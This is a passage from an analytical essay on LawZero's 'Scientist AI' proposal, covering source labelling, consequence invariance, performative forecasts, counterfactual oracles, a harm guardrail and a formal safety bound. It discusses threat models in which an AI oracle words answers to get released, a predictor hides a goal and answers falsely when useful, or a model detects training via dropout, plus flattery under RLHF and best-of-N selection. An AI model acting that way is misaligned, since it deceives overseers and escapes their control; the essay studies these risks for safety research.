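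"This remedy works" could come to mean "people believe this remedy works", which would turn the Predictor into something like the human simulator in the vault example. People's statements depend more directly on their beliefs than on the facts, so beliefs often predict statements better. In an invented case, people recommend a remedy 95 per cent of the time if their community believes in it and 10 per cent of the time if not, and communities are right about remedies six times in ten. A variable that represents the community's belief would give a believed remedy a 0.95 probability of being recommended, while one that represents the truth would give an effective remedy a probability of only 0.61. Training might therefore shift the meaning from truth to belief to fit the data better.

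According to Bengio and colleagues, the rest of the data should prevent this. The word "works" also appears in trial results, deductions, translations and statements that contradict one another. A variable with a hidden second meaning might fit some of these records but would conflict with others, so a model that used it would need a longer description. The Explainer can also propose a separate variable for the community's belief, which leaves less reason to distort the variable for truth.

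This reply is more convincing for some words than for others. Researchers have measured whether thousands of drugs work, and what the Predictor learns from those results may carry over to an untested remedy. Nobody has directly measured whether a politician meant to deceive, so that phrase's meaning would rest almost entirely on what people say about each other. Bengio and colleagues call both premises assumptions that need testing, and recommend that the Predictor express uncertainty or abstain when the data do little to determine a statement's meaning.

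### When every source has an interest

For some new drugs, every available statement may come from the manufacturer, its investors or hopeful patients. Suppose a seller has praised 90 of its 100 drugs and nobody has tested any of them. There are at least two explanations:

- The seller is truthful, and 90 of the drugs work.
- The seller praises nine drugs in ten regardless, and half of them work.

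Both explanations predict the seller's statements equally well, so more statements of the same kind can't show which is right. If the Predictor considers the explanations equally likely, it gives a praised drug a probability of $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5$, or 0.75. The right figure under the second explanation is 0.5, so the seller's wish has regained some influence without any test.

Evidence from other fields can help. If the Predictor has learned from tested products that sellers nearly always praise what they sell, it might give the second explanation a probability of 0.95, which would lower its estimate for the drug to 0.53. Bengio and colleagues hope the Predictor will learn causes like this one, which apply across many contexts. This works only if the record shows that the speaker is a seller, so it would fail for an article the company wrote under a doctor's name.

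Bengio and colleagues also require that the data become sufficiently informative about the world as the dataset grows, and that nobody has selected the data to steer the Predictor. A field in which only interested parties publish may meet neither requirement. An honest Predictor can then at most give a probability close to its prior, which helps a patient little but is better than repeating the claims in the brochure.

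### Moral claims

One objection to contextualization is that it has to take a side on whether moral statements can be true. Non-cognitivists hold that these statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while other philosophers think some of them are true. Bengio and colleagues reply that both sides can accept a record that a certain person said "torture is wrong", since nobody disputes that the person said it. They don't guarantee that the Predictor will converge on the moral truth if moral statements can be true, and they limit their accuracy argument to statements with a determinate truth value.

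The reply works for storing moral claims, but users may also ask about them. Somebody has to decide whether "giving a dying patient false hope is wrong" is a claim about the world, whose truth becomes a latent variable, or an expression of preference like the one about red. If it is treated as a claim about the world, the Predictor will produce a probability for it. The shortest explanation of why so many people say it may be that they share an attitude. The probability could then reflect how common the attitude is, and users could mistake it for the probability that the attitude is correct. What people want would then influence an answer that looks factual.

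Questions that name a standard avoid much of this difficulty. LawZero notes that the Predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a particular moral principle without caring about the principle. A hospital could ask whether a leaflet breaks its rule on informed consent, and the people who wrote the rule would remain responsible for it.

### Experiments with source labels

Nobody appears to have tested the full method. Bengio and colleagues give a set of requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and leave empirical validation to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say this work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales.

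*Epistemic Goggles* (2026) reports a related experiment. It leaves the training text as it is and uses a separately trained module to edit the gradients, which determine how training changes a model's parameters. The aim is for the model to learn a planted claim together with a frame for it, such as where it came from. The researchers then checked when the trained model mentioned the source:

- It did so in nearly all answers to questions about whether the planted content was real.
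- On a set of questions that all raised the planted claim, it cited the source in 79 per cent of the answers that resisted the claim.
- On a mixed set of questions, it cited the source in 10 per cent of such answers.
- On neutral questions, it never mentioned the source.

The researchers think this pattern is better explained by a model that has learned the claim's status than by one that has learned to repeat a label everywhere. This is encouraging for LawZero, because a Predictor also has to keep track of where a claim came from and use that information only where it matters. But mentioning a source is much easier than weighing it, and the experiment does not show whether a model could learn from its training data that the seller's praise should not change the odds and the laboratory's report should multiply them by eight.

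Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about the same claim both as a fact and as a communication act, and checking that the answers differ where they should. They also suggest paraphrasing or translating a question, which should leave the answer unchanged. Although the design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, they think adapting an existing language model to contextualized data could provide early evidence.

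A more direct test for human-goal bias would use drugs whose effects are known. Researchers could remove the trial results for some of these drugs from the training data, keep the brochures and patients' posts, and compare the Predictor's probabilities with the removed results. They could then add more brochures and see whether the probabilities rise.

### Who sorts the records

The dataset would be far too large for people to sort by hand, and Bengio and colleagues intend to automate the sorting. Someone still has to write the sorter's rules or label its training examples. *FactAppeal* (2025), a project on news reporting, gives an example of such rules. Annotators tag each factual claim and its source, and can also tag the source's credentials and the time of the statement. If an article says only "sources say", they leave the type of source blank. If a sentence mixes factual and other content,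 they pick out the factual part. The researchers trained a model on sentences annotated this way.

These rules identify who claimed what, which covers most of what contextualization needs, but they don't determine which claims are established. The sorter has the most influence when deciding this. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that scientists drew from many observations, rather than single measurements, program outputs or proofs, so somebody has to decide they are secure enough to count as facts. Rudner's argument applies to this decision, because how secure a conclusion must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Few people would object to these two examples, but a developer who applied the same exception to "dioxin has a safe dose" would settle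 a scientific dispute before training began.

Measurements can also require judgement. Teams of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides from the dioxin study. If the sorter recorded each count as the true number, the records would contradict one another, and Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence has probability zero. The sorter could instead record what each team reported, but then the Predictor would have fewer established facts for learning whom to trust.

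A sorter's mistakes can also favour somebody. If developers used a language model trained on human ratings to sort the data, evaluators' wishes could affect which claims it accepts as facts. A manufacturer that knew the sorting rules could present its claims as a table of measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect sorting errors to be rare, and propose checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake. They acknowledge that contextualization doesn't rule out attacks on the sorter. But if the developers published their records, anyone could check whether the sorter had recorded a manufacturer's claims as measurements.

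## Keeping consequences out of the training signal

Separating claims from facts is meant to stop the Predictor from copying the goals of the people who wrote its data, but training could still give it new goals. For example, a system scored on its forecasts could learn to influence the events it predicts. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly.

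LawZero's researchers try to prevent this with consequence invariance, their rule that keeps the effects of answers out of the training signal.

### What consequence invariance forbids

Bengio and colleagues first state the requirement in words: nothing in training may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The rule covers the training objective, parameter updates and the choice among saved versions. It applies to consequences that have happened and to those that developers only predict or want.

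The rule forbids two common practices:

- Developers may not reward a system for the effects of its answers, such as approval, sales or even recovered patients.
- They may not release several trained versions and keep the one that does best in use. This holds even if "best" means most accurate, because a version can become accurate by influencing events.

Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. They can penalize a forecast for departing from the posterior, but not for leading to something bad.

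The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. A relabelling $\sigma$ swaps possible futures with one another while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One example is to swap heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A Predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such relabelling and every question it covers, where $\sigma y$ is the statement $y$ after the swap. A training objective $J$ is invariant if $J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$, where $\sigma Q$ is the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the relabelled one. A training process is invariant if a step from $Q$ to $Q'$ is always as probable as the step from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$. Bengio and colleagues require invariance of the objective and the process, but not of every Predictor along the way, since a half-trained one will make lopsided errors.

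One of their examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's forecast influences the direction. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will rise, that becomes the real probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a Predictor could push the number toward 10 without error by announcing 3/4 when the number is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above.

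An invariant Predictor can't push the number toward 10. Swapping up and down turns position 5 into position −5, so a Predictor that announces 3/4 at 5 must announce 1/4 at −5, but pushing toward 10 requires announcing 3/4 at both. However, a Predictor that pushes the number toward 0 passes the invariance test, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

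### Why the posterior passes and RLHF fails

The posterior depends only on the prior and the dataset $D_n$. A relabelling preserves the prior, and it leaves the dataset alone because the dataset lies in the past. Therefore

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y,\sigma x,D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x,D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y,x,D_n)}{P_0(x,D_n)}=P_n(y \mid x).$$

A Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question passes too, so invariance doesn't imply accuracy.

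RLHF breaks the rule because it rewards an answer for the evaluator's approval, which is a consequence of the answer. Of two equally accurate systems, RLHF rewards the one that wins more approval, and if the evaluator's preferences were reversed, it would reward the other system. Bengio and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that any objective with such a preference between equally probable futures violates the formal definition. Replacing the evaluator with a reward model doesn't help, since the rule also forbids rewards for predicted consequences.

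Outsiders would find it hard to check a system for invariance from its answers alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training loss into two parts. The first fits explanations to past data. The second uses those explanations to predict the future, but errors in the predictions can't change the explanations. They haven't yet shown that this split satisfies the formal definition, and how exactly the verbal rule relates to the mathematics is also an open question.

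### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability of a run on a bank. A forecast of 50 per cent or more frightens depositors and makes a run 90 per cent likely, while a lower forecast leaves the probability at 5 per cent. In a second version, a forecast of 50 per cent or more prompts the central bank to lend money, which makes a run less likely than a lower forecast would.

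| Published forecast | Probability of a run if warnings frighten depositors | Probability of a run if warnings bring a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In the first version, a forecast of either 0.05 or 0.90 is accurate if the newspaper publishes it, and no evidence about the bank's finances can show which is correct. In the second, no published forecast is accurate. Both are examples of performative prediction, in which publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event.

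The sudden jump at 0.5 causes the second problem. If the probability of a run changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must be correct. For example, if the probability fell steadily from 0.90 at a forecast of 0 to 0.05 at a forecast of 1, a forecast of about 0.49 would be correct.

Proper scoring rules do not guarantee honesty when a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that a forecast of $q$ makes the probability of a bank run $0.3+0.5q$, so only a forecast of 0.6 matches the resulting probability. The expected Brier penalty is $0.30-0.10q$, which is 0.24 for the honest forecast and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing that a run is certain, although its probability is then only 0.8. Exaggerating makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it.

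In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases of this kind. Under fairly mild conditions, and leaving aside forecasts of 0 and 1, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability that results from it. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to Brier's, errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is bounded. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

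One self-consistent forecast can also score better than another. In the first bank story, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.90 and about 0.05 for a forecast of 0.05, so a system trained on the score would announce 0.05 and keep depositors calm. But if the chance of a run were 20 per cent even after a reassuring forecast, a forecast of 0.20 would have an expected penalty of 0.16. The system would then score better by announcing 0.90 and causing the run, even though nobody had rewarded it for bank failures.

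### Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

One remedy is to score only forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily capable, has the goal of escaping, and could word an answer to make readers release it.

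In their design, a random event $E$ occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads it. Its reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is the score. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents that world beside the actual one in a single diagram. The actual world has no influence on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

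This method makes answers less accurate once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6, whereas a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

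This inaccuracy can be useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead someone to prevent the predicted outcome. In the second bank story, the oracle would announce 0.90, the probability of a run without a warning, and the central bank would step in. The paper also proposes a version in which answers go unread only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers.

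The original design requires somebody to measure the outcome even when the oracle's answer is hidden. If people ask whether a treatment works, they must test it even if they never see the answer. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

### Hypothetical announcements

The Scientist AI uses a related idea. Fornasiere and colleagues say developers should ask the Predictor during training how probable an event would be if the system announced a particular figure, even if it would actually announce another. In the first bank story, the right answer is 0.05 for an announcement of 0.3 and 0.90 for an announcement of 0.7. Because each question specifies the announcement, it has one correct answer, and the Predictor can't improve its score by choosing what to announce.

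The Predictor must treat the announcement as an intervention, a change made from outside, rather than as evidence. Someone who learns that a good forecaster has announced 0.90 may infer that the bank was already in trouble. Treating the announcement as an intervention rules out this inference, because the announcement can then change beliefs about what depositors will do next but not about the bank's past accounts.

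Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately remains an open problem. Records show what happened after the actual announcement, not what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

After training, the Scaffold can try different announcements to find one that would come true. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. It might choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the first bank story, that forecast is 0.05. If none would come true, it can choose the forecast with the smallest error. In the second story, that forecast is just under 0.5, which is hardly worth publishing because it is still wrong by about 0.4.

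Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, a different criterion that ignores consequences. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the Scaffold would announce 0.90 and cause the run. A preference for avoiding bank runs is a human goal, but here it would appear in code that an auditor can read and wouldn't affect what the Predictor learns.

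### The guardrail

The Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail on its own answers. The designers specify a harmful event $H$. The Predictor then estimates its probability if the system releases the answer, $p_1$, and if it withholds the answer, $p_0$. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system gives no prediction.

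In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a probability of 0.55 that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 2 per cent, $\Delta$ would be 3.04, a 21-fold increase in the odds of harm, and the system would abstain. In the first bank story, if the risk were 5 per cent with no announcement, announcing 0.90 would give a $\Delta$ of 5.14.

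Because the guardrail measures changes in risk in log-odds, it is strict about rare harms. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it blocks an answer that raises a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but allows one that raises a risk from 50 to 52 per cent. The designers can correct for this by choosing different thresholds for different harms.

The method also assumes that giving no answer is the safe option. A patient who asks about chest pain and gets none may stay at home when they should go to hospital. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings like this need a separate analysis.

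Many small risks can also add up. A hundred answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm would all stay below a threshold of 0.1. If their effects accumulated, they would multiply the odds of harm by $e^9$, or roughly 8,100, turning a risk of one in a million into about 0.8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the risk that the system adds over its whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee that the total stays below this limit, so they separately assume that it would if the answers came from the exact posterior.

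### The safety bound

A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would add more risk than $A_{\text{safe}}$ even with the guardrail in place. The posterior, and not the Predictor's own opinion, determines how much risk they add. The main theorem states that at every step of training

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both quantities refer to bands of Predictors with nearly the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when developers set the parameters at random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. If training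 could multiply the share by a million, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented this work as a formal safety case, but the proof covers only part of the argument.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite and training reaches only Predictors that were possible at the start | Proved |
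| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued |
| Training does little to favour them | Argued |
| The exact posterior, behind the guardrail, adds less risk than $A_{\text{safe}}$ | Assumed |

The inequality takes only a few lines to derive, so its usefulness depends on whether both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal toward dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something that affects the updates, such as gradient size.

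Their argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements about each. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure may greatly understate how common dangerous Predictors are, because neural networks generalize. A Predictor that had learned one false rule, such as "encouragement never harms a user", could make all 10,000 mistakes. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band had learned that rule, at least 1 per cent of the band would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can break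 down if harmful errors lie in directions in which Predictors commonly vary.

They also prove a simpler result that doesn't need the bound. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This offers little reassurance about real systems, because their training always stops before that point.

### Measuring how rare dangerous Predictors are

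Nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is especially hard to estimate because it describes networks before training. A random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers can't just sample from the low-loss bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to study rare states. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they propose choosing a harmless property as a stand-in for danger and testing whether gradients or other quantities available during training can predict it among networks with equal losses. If these quantities can predict the stand-in, training might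 also favour dangerous networks.

### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantee to harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor itself. They exclude:

- people who misuse an honest Predictor;
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power;
- a prior or dataset that someone has manipulated to steer the answers;
- hostile queries designed to defeat the system;
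- AI agents built on top of the Predictor;
- several Predictors that influence one another.

These exclusions matter for human-goal bias. If a manufacturer hid its failed trials, even an exact posterior could overstate a drug's benefit, and the theorem would not protect against that error. The theorem also covers only the harm that the designers specified. If $H$ referred only to an escape from human control, a Predictor that overstated every drug's benefit by ten percentage points could count as safe.

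### Goals that nobody rewarded

A network trained only for accuracy might still develop an inner process that plans toward a goal no reward refers to, and gives accurate answers until a false one would help achieve it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to show up in the Predictor's explanations or make coordinated errors, which would increase the training loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

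These obstacles make hidden goals less likely but don't rule them out. The Scaffold may include earlier questions in the context, and copies of one network could follow the same plan without exchanging messages. Bengio and colleagues also concede that some of what the network represents may never appear in words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Errors that appeared only after training would not increase the training loss, so it matters whether a model can tell training from use. LawZero lists a 2026 study in which language models recognized dropout and random noise applied to their internal activations. Developers often use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, during training, so it could in principle reveal to a model that it is being trained. The study tested ordinary language models, not the Scientist AI.

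### Consequences in later training runs

Developers may record what happens after they release a Predictor and include it in the training data for a later one. If a published forecast causes a bank run, the next Predictor will learn from that bank run. Earlier answers therefore influence later training, although no single training run rewards them for doing so.

This loop doesn't necessarily create a goal. In the example where a forecast of $q$ makes the probability of a run $0.3+0.5q$, suppose the first Predictor announces 0 and each later one learns the probability that the previous announcement produced. The forecasts would go from 0 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.53, approaching the honest figure of 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several kinds of repeated learning lead to forecasts that come true, or nearly so. In the first bank story, however, the forecasts would settle at 0.90 if the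 first was at least 0.5 and at 0.05 otherwise, so an early mistake could keep confirming itself.

Selection by the developers is a greater danger. If a company trains ten versions and keeps the one that users rate highest, it applies best-of-$N$ selection to whole systems. Any version that happens to flatter users has an advantage, even if each training run was perfectly invariant. The rule against choosing versions by their consequences forbids this. But a company could produce the same effect over several years by dropping designs that sell badly, and inspecting one run's code wouldn't reveal it.

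### Whether a disinterested predictor is useful enough

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 version of the proposal, argues that a system that can't act will fall behind systems that can. Good scientists decide what to find out next, and observation alone often can't separate cause from correlation. If doctors give a drug mainly to healthier patients, those who take it will recover more often even if the drug does nothing.

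The point about causes is correct, but learning about them only requires that somebody intervenes. A randomized trial provides the same causal evidence whoever ran it, and the Predictor can learn from the published measurements. Another reader replied to the post that simple assumptions also help, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The 2026 design explicitly includes causal models and questions about interventions, which answers part of the criticism.

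The argument about speed is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues would let people or the Scaffold choose experiments, search databases and run programs, then give the results to the Predictor as evidence. If a learned component chooses the tools, its measure of success must be better predictions, not effects in the world. They warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would restore the pressure they want to remove. A rival developer without this restriction could train on such results freely, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown by experiment that their design can compete.

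The post also observes that a system without goals can still recommend dangerous actions. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail could withhold the plan if the Predictor detected the risk. If the Predictor missed the risk and someone built the agent, the safety theorem would not cover the agent's actions.
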